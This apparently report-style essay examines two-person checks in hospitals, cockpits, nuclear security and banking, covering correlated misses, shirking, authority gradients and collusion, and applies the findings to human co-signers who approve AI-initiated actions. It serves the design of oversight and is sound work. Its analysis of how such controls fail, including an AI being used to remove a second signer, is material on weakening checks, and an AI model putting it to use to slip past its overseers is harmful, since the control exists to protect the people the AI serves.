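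One randomised experiment was more encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) put pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses through a simulated case containing deliberate errors. Seven of the 21 pairs required to double-check caught an error, compared with two of the 22 pairs that were not required to. Many errors still got through, and in some pairs the second nurse made things worse by hurrying the first or wrongly reassuring her when she had doubts.

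Nurses rarely make independent checks, even when hospital policy requires them. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these and set out the steps in a flow chart. The nurses independently checked only 36 of them. For another 3,296, a second nurse checked the dose but had already learned at least one detail from the first. Judging by the signatures alone, a manager would have thought compliance was almost perfect.

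Those primed checks had no measurable benefit. The observers and a reviewer, who compared their notes with the patients' charts, found 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete double check and 71 without one. They counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Only 231 of the doses lacked a complete double check, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

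The result was different when nurses could choose. They asked for a second check on 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require one, and errors were less common on those doses, at 29 per 100 compared with 37 per 100 on the others. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for a check probably has a particular doubt, so her colleague knows what to look for. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't doing two things at once, so some of the difference may come from calmer working conditions.

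The Sydney nurses made too few independent checks to show whether such checks work. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, tested them in a randomised simulation. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with errors planted among them, checking sometimes alone and sometimes independently in pairs. They caught 66.3 per cent of the errors alone and 77.7 per cent in pairs.

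That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than multiplying the miss rates would predict. If a lone nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors, two equally careful nurses with unrelated misses should both miss about 11 per cent, but the pairs missed 22 per cent. By the formula, a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses would explain the whole shortfall if nobody made less effort when paired. But some nurses did make less effort, as those with less than five years' experience caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

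The less experienced nurses did not catch more errors by double-checking. They caught 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference small enough to be chance. Experienced nurses caught 63 per cent alone and 83 per cent in pairs. Oddly, the less experienced nurses did better on their own, perhaps because they followed each step more conscientiously when they didn't expect a colleague to check too, but the trial didn't establish this.

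Each independent check added about five minutes per set of medicines. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, nurses overwhelmingly said such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Even in a simulation, staff may skip most of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in which hospital staff looked for hazards while giving an opioid, the median participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check.

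Some hospitals and researchers now want fewer double checks. The British project *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is preparing to test a way of removing unnecessary ones. ECRI's *Independent double checks*, which gives the recommendations of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, defends double checks only if hospitals use them "judiciously". It includes a calculation in which an independent check lowers the error rate to 1 in 200. This would happen if, for example, the first nurse made an error 1 time in 20 and the second missed 1 error in 10. The calculation assumes that the first nurse's errors are no harder than usual for the second to spot.

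Selective double-checking seems right for hospitals, where five minutes spent on a vitamin tablet is time taken from another patient. It would also suit high-consequence AI-initiated actions, provided the list of them were short. An 11-point improvement in error detection is worth five minutes before deleting a company's customer records, but not before sending each routine email.

### Can adding people make a system less safe?

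After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the plants less secure. His argument is about redundancy, which means using several people or parts for a job that one could do, so that if one fails, the others can cover for it.

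Sagan gave three reasons for doubt. An extra component can bring down the whole system, as when an extra aircraft engine catches fire or an extra guard turns out to be working for the terrorists. People may also shirk when they know others are on duty. And people who feel safer may take more risks. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design writer Don Norman gives the example of operators who run a machine past its first safety limit because they trust the second to stop it.

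Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that the result depends heavily on that rule. He tried multiplying every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each one added instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each rule.

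| Guards | Subtract 15 points for each added guard | Multiply by 0.85 for each added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's rule, a sixth guard makes the whole force useless, which is hard to believe. Bunn thinks his own version is more plausible because so many sites employ large numbers of guards. If each addition reduces each guard's effectiveness by only 5 per cent, the force soon becomes almost 100 per cent effective. He also points out that a larger force can be braver, since guards who expect to lose may run away, and that a site needs enough staff before it can apply a two-person rule. But neither he nor Sagan had data on how much guards shirk. Both calculations also treat the guards' failures as unrelated, so they are probably too optimistic about large groups.

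*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a computer simulation of a security force that keeps hiring guards whenever people feel unsafe. In the model, infiltration by insiders could make the force less effective as it grew, and shirking made that worse. Risk-taking alone did not have this effect. The simulation does not settle the disagreement, because Ghaffarzadegan built it mainly from Sagan's hypotheses. It shows that they are consistent with one another and could produce the effect, but not how often they do.

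Real examples are suggestive at best. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. He suspects the errors survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but the reviewers could equally have missed them because none of their documents showed which way up the switches were.

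Sagan's worry about insiders applies less to co-signers than to guards, because when an action needs everyone's approval, a disloyal extra co-signer can block it but can't push it through alone. His point about shirking applies fully to co-signers, and the table suggests that going from two co-signers to four or five may add little, even under Bunn's more hopeful rule.

The best reply to Sagan is that organisations can reduce shirking. Cymek's pairs outperformed a lone monitor when each person expected individual feedback. In an earlier Berlin experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, the prospect of such feedback also reduced loafing. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), accountability made people check more accurately and for longer, and a person's position in a series of checks could either strengthen or obscure that accountability.

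Keeping the two checks separate also helps. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. The published summary doesn't compare pairs with people working alone, so it isn't evidence that two checkers catch more errors than one.

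In the example at the start, with a correlation of 0.25, the pair missed 22 per cent of errors. They would miss 8 per cent if individual scoring restored each person's full effort, and 16 per cent if separate checking removed the correlation but they kept loafing. Scoring therefore helps more in this example, and separate checking could not remove all of the correlation anyway. It stops one person from influencing the other, but both may still miss the same hard-to-spot errors, or share a mistaken belief as Citibank's three approvers did.

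Scoring checkers is difficult in practice because an error they miss can't be counted until someone finds it. The experimenters knew what participants had missed because they had planted the errors. An organisation would likewise have to mix test requests with known faults into the real ones, or else wait for the harm to appear.

AI-initiated actions are also hard to check independently, because the co-signer would have to decide from the original records what should happen before looking at the proposal. That is manageable when there are two known options, such as paying or rejecting an invoice. A person and an AI system can then decide separately, and a second person is needed only when they disagree. Deciding first is much harder when the system proposes something the co-signer would never have thought of.

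## Why do co-pilots fail to stop a captain's mistake?

In most of the experiments on paired checking, people could point out an error with little risk to themselves. On an airliner, the person checking is often the junior pilot, and stopping a mistake may mean telling the captain he is wrong. Safety researchers use the term "authority gradient" for a difference in rank or standing that makes one person reluctant to challenge another.

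### How two pilots divide the work

An airliner's captain and first officer, or co-pilot, usually take turns flying. The pilot flying handles the controls or manages the autopilot. The pilot monitoring looks after other instruments, reads checklists and makes callouts, which are set phrases announcing something the pilot flying should know. For example, the pilot monitoring says "one thousand to go" when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. The two also check each other's actions. If one enters a new altitude, for instance, the other reads the setting and confirms it.

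The pilot monitoring must also challenge the other pilot's errors before they endanger the flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The captain keeps final authority in either role. On about half of all flights, then, a junior pilot monitors a senior one.

A second pilot is less useful when both pilots neglect the same instrument. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. Over 375 seconds, pilots flying by hand spent an average of 213 seconds looking at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is level. With the autopilot on, they spent only 48. The monitoring pilots also watched it less, for 40 seconds instead of 59. Both pilots looked more at the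 navigation display instead. They would therefore tend to miss the same things, even if neither was lazy or afraid to speak up.

### What accident records can show

The 1994 study covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 for which the Board found the crew at least partly responsible. In 31 of them, someone failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. Of the 70 errors that went unchallenged, 53 were among the causes of an accident and another 12 were contributing factors.

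None of this shows how often co-pilots fail, because when a first officer stops a captain from descending too low, there is no accident to include in the sample. Suppose captains make 10,000 dangerous errors and first officers stop 9,900 of them. If the other 100 all end in crashes, investigators will find a failure to monitor or challenge in every crash, even though first officers stopped 99 per cent of the errors.

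The study's figures on who was flying are more informative because they can be compared with flights in general. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, against about half of all flights. This could be partly because captains tend to take the controls in bad weather and steer the aircraft on the ground. The Board therefore set aside 22 accidents in which the captain might have been flying for such reasons. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains flew exactly half of such flights, they would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents by chance about one time in 270.

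The Board nevertheless drew no conclusion from the pattern, and reluctance to challenge a captain is only one possible explanation. Another is that captains make worse decisions when they are also flying the aircraft. In a NASA simulator experiment that the Board cites, captains who were flying took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine.

The records also don't show whether a silent co-pilot missed the error or saw it and kept quiet. Jarvis objects that investigators infer "inadequate monitoring" from a crew missing something, without any record of where the pilots were looking. If co-pilots aren't noticing errors, encouraging them to speak up won't help much.

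Still, the kinds of error that went unchallenged suggest that difficulty in speaking up was part of the problem. Poor tactical decisions, nearly all of them by captains, made up 22 per cent of the crews' original errors but 40 per cent of the unchallenged ones. The most common was failing to abandon a bad landing approach. The NTSB points out that a first officer watching such an approach has no obvious moment to object and can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act. Reminding a captain to switch on a piece of equipment is much easier, because nobody can argue about whether it is on.

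### The collision at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same runway in fog at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. A KLM aircraft stood at one end, ready to take off, while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards it. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was a senior instructor who had recently tested the first officer for his 747 qualification.

The cockpit recording in the Spanish investigators' published report shows that the first officer challenged the captain once. When the captain began to open the throttles, the first officer told him to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said he knew that and told him to ask for it.

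The controller then gave them a route to follow after take-off, but not permission to take off. While the first officer was still repeating the route over the radio, the captain released the brakes and said they were going. This time the first officer did not object. He ended his message by saying they were "now at take-off", and the controller apparently thought he meant they were waiting in position. The controller told them to stand by, but the Pan Am crew spoke at the same moment and the two transmissions interfered with each other.

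A few seconds later, the KLM crew could hear the Pan Am pilots promise to report when they had left the runway. The flight engineer, the third member of the KLM crew, asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain asked what he had said, and the engineer repeated the question, naming the Pan Am aircraft. The captain answered with an emphatic yes. Nobody raised the matter again, and less than 20 seconds later the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

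The engineer had noticed the decisive evidence and mentioned it twice, but only as a question, and the captain answered with a confident yes. A direct challenge, such as "Stop, Pan Am is still on the runway," would have required the engineer to be surer than he probably was and to give an order to one of the airline's most senior pilots.

Rank may not fully explain what happened. The Dutch authorities put more weight on the confusing radio messages, and the first officer may have believed by then that the crew had clearance. But the engineer had doubts and dropped them when the captain disagreed.

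### How rank changes a challenge

In the late 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, who studied crew communication for NASA, asked airline pilots what they would say to a colleague in various situations. In one, the weather radar showed a storm ahead and the other pilot was not turning. Captains tended to choose a command, such as to turn by a certain number of degrees, while first officers tended to choose a hint, such as a remark that the storm looked bad.

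The captain has to infer from a hint that the first officer wants to change course, and a busy captain may take the hint as small talk. Pilots of both ranks thought well of a statement of what the crew needed to do, such as "We need to turn right about now," because it makes the action clear without sounding like an order to a superior. The pilots in these experiments had time to think and were in no danger, so their answers may not match what they would say in flight.

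Ben Berman observed 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit at three airlines. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports that he recorded 899 departures from procedure, counting even minor ones. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, including 140 late or missing "one thousand to go" calls. The crews caught or discussed only 18 per cent of the 899. Captains caught 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations when they were monitoring, compared with 12.1 per cent for first officers in the same role.

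This is better evidence about rank than the accident study, because Berman also saw the flights on which a co-pilot's challenge worked. It still doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because captains usually have more experience and may notice more, and captains and co-pilots may make different mistakes for each other to catch.

Some of the silence was probably sensible. Crews followed procedure in the vast majority of cases, and 89 per cent of the deviations the researchers assessed had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Dismukes and Berman note that a first officer has to consider whether constantly pointing out trivial slips would make the cockpit tense. Pilots had less excuse for omitting callouts on 11 approaches that were outside the airline's limits for a stable approach. Eight of those were still unstable after the last point at which the crew should have checked.

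Some first officers hesitate even when the captain has stopped responding. Fabre (2018), in *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, describes a 1970s simulator study in which captains pretended to collapse during the approach to land. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control. Fabre expects pilots would do better today.

### Training, scripts and taking control

Airlines responded to Tenerife and similar accidents with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, question decisions and use everyone's help. The training teaches captains to invite challenges and junior pilots to make them. United Airlines began one of the first full programmes in 1981, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the training compulsory for large airlines in the late 1990s.

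The NTSB wanted pilots to practise challenging each other's mistakes as well as discuss doing so in a classroom. It proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate error in the simulator for the other pilot to catch. The Board thought this was worth the risk of teaching the flying pilot a bad habit. New first officers probably needed the practice most, since more than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in the job.

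Some training also gives pilots a script for becoming more forceful. One version, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. If an approach is too low, the first officer might ask the captain what height they should be at, then say they are below it, then tell the captain to climb, and finally take control. With a script, the first officer is following a procedure instead of personally defying the captain. A captain who has learned the same script will also recognise the second remark as a warning.

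Many airlines go further and require the pilot monitoring to take over if the pilot flying does not respond properly to two challenges, on the assumption that he is incapacitated. This rule suits cases where the captain has collapsed or is concentrating so hard on one problem that he no longer hears anything else.

The rule is much less useful when the captain answers but is wrong, as at Tenerife. Fabre describes another case, the 2011 crash of First Air flight 6560 in the Canadian Arctic, which killed twelve people. The first officer repeatedly warned that the aircraft was off course and suggested abandoning the landing. The captain, who knew the region far better, believed that the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. The first officer spoke up, as CRM training recommends, but left the decision with the captain.

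Letting the first officer take over after any disagreement would create a different danger, because first officers can be wrong too and two people might fight over the controls. Fabre argues against abolishing rank, citing the captain who successfully landed a US Airways jet on the Hudson River in 2009. She also thinks a lack of hierarchy contributed to the crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris that year, when two first officers were at the controls.

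A narrower solution, which many airlines use, is to let either pilot call off a landing and require the other to comply. If the first officer is wrong to call it off, the flight usually loses only some time and fuel, whereas a wrong decision to land can kill everyone on board. A co-signing rule for AI-initiated actions could work the same way, but only where stopping is safe. One doubtful co-signer could then stop an action, however confidently the AI system or a senior colleague responds to the doubt.

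There is good evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training improves how pilots behave in training, but only weak evidence that it reduces accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations. Trainees generally liked the courses, and their attitudes and behaviour often improved, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying had become safer. Attitudes tend to return to their earlier level without refresher training, according to FAA and NASA research cited by the NTSB.

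Accident rates fell in the decades when airlines introduced CRM, but aircraft also gained better engines and warning systems. In a 1997 audit, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 169 accidents involving major US airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance had helped cause about 30 per cent of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly. The audit shows that better teamwork could still have prevented accidents, but it doesn't show that more training would have produced that teamwork. Training had also not removed the gap between captains and first officers by the time of Berman's flights.

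### Two people in the cockpit after Germanwings

Sometimes a second person in the cockpit matters more for being able to open the door than for checking the pilot's work. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not break down the door because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out.

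Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, one of them a pilot. In practice, this meant a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot went to the toilet. An attendant would not meet the US Air Force's standard for a two-person team, which requires each member to be able to detect an incorrect act, but would have heard the captain trying to get in and could have opened the door.

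The agency relaxed its advice in 2016 and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it did not improve safety and could help a hijacker, because staff had to open the cockpit door more often and for longer. A pilot determined to crash might also overpower the attendant or act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

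Both arguments are plausible, and testing them against each other would be very hard. Pilots so rarely crash airliners deliberately that an airline could follow either policy for decades without learning which was safer.

### Proposals to fly with fewer pilots

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that airlines could make some long flights with fewer pilots. EASA commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty.

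*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a simulator exercise in which a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers could not find a substitute for this kind of cross-checking. Software might check some predictable tasks, but they thought that current technology could not check every decision, so the pilot would have to check the rest alone.

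A colleague also notices when a pilot falls ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Rutten and colleagues found existing sensors less reliable, especially when the pilot was only partly incapacitated. The resting pilot might not be much help at first, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

In June 2025, EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The research did not measure how much more dangerous one pilot would be. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, and one of the simulator experiments had few participants. In that experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The agency in effect put the burden of proving safety on supporters of the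 change.

According to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. Its rulemaking now focuses on "smart cockpit" technology, which would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. Any such system must first be shown to help on normal two-pilot flights.

*RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), from the pilots' union ALPA, warned that pressure for smaller crews had not ended. In December 2026 a federation of transport unions joined the campaign against smaller crews, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, so their opposition adds little to the evidence on safety.

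Permission to fly alone also usually comes with conditions, which pilots may ignore. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew an authorisation that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the previous rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

An organisation that wants software to replace one of two human co-signers could follow the European agency's sequence. It would run the software alongside both people and record which errors the software and each person caught. If the second person caught serious errors that the software missed, it would be too early to remove that person.

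## When do co-signers collude or keep silent for each other?

Collusion is an agreement between people who should be checking each other to let a forbidden act pass or go unreported. Two-person rules protect against misconduct only if such agreements are rare. Some people keep quiet because they are sharing the proceeds or don't want to get a colleague into trouble, whereas a first officer who says nothing usually wants the flight to land safely.

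### When collusion pays

Jean Tirole set out the economic theory of collusion in hierarchies in 1986. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker wants to hide, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to conceal it. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for reporting, but the reward must be at least as large as the bribe the worker is willing to pay.

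A much simpler condition is enough for two co-signers. Let G be their joint gain from the forbidden act, q the chance that someone discovers it, and L1 and L2 what each would then lose, including jobs, fines and prison. Collusion pays if

G > q(L1 + L2)

In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) describe the same reasoning for a single wrongdoer, who weighs the profit against the likelihood and consequences of getting caught. They trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime.

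Suppose a clerk and a supervisor could steal $100,000 between them, and each would lose $300,000 if someone found out. If q, the chance of discovery, is 0.1, their combined expected loss is $60,000, so the theft leaves them $40,000 ahead on average. If q is 0.2, the expected loss is $120,000 and the theft doesn't pay. They break even when q is one in six.

A reward for reporting makes the supervisor's silence more expensive to buy. If the employer pays the supervisor R for exposing the clerk's plan, the clerk has to offer him at least R plus his expected loss. Collusion then pays only if G > q(L1 + L2) + R. When q is 0.1, any reward above $40,000 is enough to prevent the theft. If the employer offers the reward to whichever of the two reports the other, both need compensation for keeping quiet, so a reward above $20,000 is enough. This assumes the employer doesn't punish the person who reports.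 A large reward also gives people a reason to make false accusations.

Adding signers deters collusion less than one might expect. When q is 0.1, each extra signer with $300,000 to lose adds $30,000 to the group's expected loss. Three signers would still profit, but a fourth would make the scheme unprofitable. In practice, a larger group probably has a higher q, because more people could let the secret out.

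The condition also shows that replacing the clerk with an AI system weakens the control, because software has no job or savings to lose. Suppose the supervisor can get the system to propose the $100,000 payment and then approve it himself. Only he can now lose anything, so the expected loss when q is 0.2 falls from $120,000 to $60,000. That is less than the payment, so the theft becomes profitable, and the supervisor needs no accomplice and keeps all the money. Requiring a second human co-signer restores the second loss.

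The arithmetic depends on assumptions that may not hold. Nobody knows q in advance, some people would refuse any amount of money, and others would cover for a friend without being paid.

### Collusion at Punjab National Bank

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed fraudulent transactions worth about $1.8 billion at a branch in Mumbai. Investigators accused staff there of helping companies belonging to two jewellers, Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, by issuing "letters of undertaking", which promised that the bank would repay other banks that lent the companies money. Both jewellers have denied wrongdoing. The staff allegedly sent the letters over SWIFT without the collateral or credit approval that the bank required.

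The bank's complaint named a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, and a more junior employee, Manoj Kharat. Two cooperating employees could enter and approve a SWIFT message between them, but the names alone don't establish who did what. If Kharat entered the messages and Shetty knowingly approved them, or the other way round, they colluded. If Shetty used a colleague's login as well as his own, he was the only wrongdoer. If Kharat simply did what his superior told him, the control failed because of rank, as it can in a cockpit. Higher penalties for both might deter a colluding pair, but would do little about an obedient junior who didn't know anything was wrong.

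Whoever typed what, the missing link between SWIFT and the bank's ledger kept the chance of discovery low for years. The fraud came to light after Shetty had retired. In January 2018 the companies asked for more letters, and the new staff wanted cash as security. The companies replied that they had never had to provide any, and the staff could find no record of the earlier letters. (The next section asks whether moving people around on purpose would expose such schemes sooner.)

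### Is it harder to bribe two officials than one?

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found, in an experiment with 192 participants in Munich, that two people were easier to bribe than one. Organisations that fight corruption often recommend the four-eyes principle because they assume two people are harder to bribe.

A player acting as a client could send an official up to 12 tokens, and the experimenter tripled the gift. The official could reject it, or accept it and then decide whether to do the client a favour. The favour cost the official 4 tokens, earned the client 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

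In some groups, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still didn't agree after that, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Single officials completed 25 per cent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 per cent when each official received the full tripled bribe, and 42 per cent when they had to split it. The veto did little because reluctant officials often gave way. When two officials initially disagreed about the favour, the deal still went through 73 per cent of the time with full bribes and 53 per cent with split ones. Schikora sorted their messages into 132 statements. In more than half of these, officials argued for a strategy that would keep the bribes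 coming. They mentioned harm to others in only about 12 per cent.

Pairs were not significantly more likely than single officials to accept the money, so these figures don't quite mean that pairs were greedier. Pairs were more likely to deliver the favour afterwards, whereas a lone official more often kept the bribe and gave nothing in return, which Schikora counts as a failed deal. The experiment also represented the risk of being caught only as a fixed cost of 4 tokens, so it can't show what happens when one official could report the other.

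Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch reached a different result in 2019. According to Verbel's *Easier Together* (2024), their experiment required two people to agree before offering a bribe, which made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribery when the game was repeated. Verbel also cites an experiment by Björn Frank and colleagues in which groups of three offered more bribes than individuals did and were more likely to accept them.

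Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch applied the four-eyes rule to the bribers, while Schikora applied it to the officials. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's pairs also could not talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, pointed out that both experiments in which the rule backfired had allowed communication, and ran a small test of whether this mattered.

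Horten's 177 participants played in groups of one firm and two officials, and a bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it. When the officials could not communicate, each accepted about half the bribes, and both accepted the same bribe 25 per cent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. When they could chat for 30 seconds first, each still accepted about half, but both accepted 41 per cent of the time. Chatting helped the officials make the same choice without making them noticeably more corrupt individually, and the share of bribes that both rejected also rose.

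When the officials could talk, the correlation between their choices rose from about zero to nearly 0.6, by the earlier formula for errors that two checkers both miss. Horten's work is weak evidence on its own, because it is a student seminar paper and the participants played for snacks, but other researchers have found the same pattern. Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption* reports two experiments in which people who could talk were more dishonest together, even when they only chatted about something unrelated.

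Verbel's own experiment suggests that people are more willing to do wrong when someone else is involved, even if the two never talk. Participants could take 20 tokens in a way that gave another player 20 and cost a third player 40. They were 9 percentage points more likely to do this by accepting a bribe from the player who gained than by taking the tokens on their own initiative, although the outcome was identical. Verbel's explanation is that two people share the responsibility for a bribe. If so, a co-signer may find it easier to approve a wrongful payment that someone else has proposed than to make the same payment alone.

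Co-signers should each record a decision before they discuss the request. Pairs looking for misrouted trains also did better when they checked separately, so this rule can help catch mistakes as well as fraud. It is a disadvantage when a request is ambiguous and two people could work out the answer together.

### Pairs who profit from matching lies

Many approvals involve no briber, but two colleagues may still both gain if a false figure goes through, as when a salesman inflates his results and his manager's bonus depends on them. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*.

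Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then also rolled a die in private and reported the number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each of the 20 pairs played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the dice.

Honest players would have matched 16.7 per cent of the time, but the pairs reported a match 81.5 per cent of the time. People who played both parts alone also lied a lot, but less than the pairs, reporting a match 55 per cent of the time. Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds. An obvious lie by the first person apparently encouraged the second to lie. Five A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Of the 15 B players whose partners were less blatant, only five reported a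 match every time.

Players lied much less when one of them received fixed pay. In one version, B earned €1 whatever happened, like a checker on a fixed salary, and matches fell to about 42 per cent. That was still well over twice the honest rate, so some B players were lying purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing A's pay instead had nearly the same effect, although B still decided whether the numbers matched. Weisel and Shalvi calculated that paying B a fixed sum cut the cost of the lying by 78 per cent.

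They repeated the main parts of the experiment in Britain with similar results. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) also repeated it in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and found the same pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

Leib and colleagues combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. People lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on, and less when a third party would suffer. None of the tasks punished dishonesty, so q in the collusion condition was zero. Many participants still did not lie as much as possible, though the standard theory predicts that everyone would. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes lying easier for pairs than of how often a bank's employees would steal.

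These findings support the simple precaution of not tying a co-signer's pay to whether a request goes through. Two human co-signers who share a bonus for how quickly an AI system completes its work would be in much the same position as Weisel and Shalvi's pairs. The co-signers could both profit by falsely reporting that they had examined requests.

### What makes people report a colleague

In these experiments the second person was a potential accomplice. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries that included a "monitor" whose specific job was to report bribery. Bribery fell substantially when the monitor could expose it, because people expected the monitor to do so even though reporting had a cost.

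People who have taken part in the wrongdoing face a harder choice, because reporting it may also mean confessing. In another experiment, in *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), a briber and an official could report each other. When a report brought equal punishment for both, the option to report had mixed effects, including making corrupt relationships more stable. Perhaps each side could trust the other more when both had something to lose by talking. Leniency for the official offset this stabilizing effect. Leib likewise suggests that managers should forgive whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing.

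Collective punishment has a similar difficulty, because an employee who knows that the whole team will suffer for one member's fraud has good reason to prevent it but equally good reason to hide it once it has happened. In a tax-reporting game played by more than 700 people in Britain, the threat of punishing a whole group deterred cheating more than the threat of punishing only the cheat (*Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*, Aarhus University, 2026). Groups were no more dishonest than individuals in this study, probably because their members could not communicate. The players decided only whether to cheat, so the game did not test whether they would report someone who already had.

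Checkers may also be lenient because people like them for it. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave participants a chance to cheat for money and assigned each a leader who could check their reports. Participants thought leaders who checked less often were more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when cheating benefited both sides, but not when it was at the leader's expense. Colleagues may likewise prefer a co-signer who approves everything and see a thorough one as difficult.

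### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had roughly 200 missile launch officers, who worked in pairs under the launch rules described earlier. Between November 2011 and November 2013, officers there sent each other answers to their monthly proficiency tests by phone. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) identified four officers as central to the exchange. Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the tests covered emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles.

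The officers cheated on exams but did not jointly break the rules for launching a missile. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear forces, said the cheating had never put the safety or security of the weapons at risk. The case is still evidence about whether people in a two-person system report each other, because officers had a duty to disclose information that might disqualify someone from nuclear work, and for two years nobody told the Air Force about the cheating.

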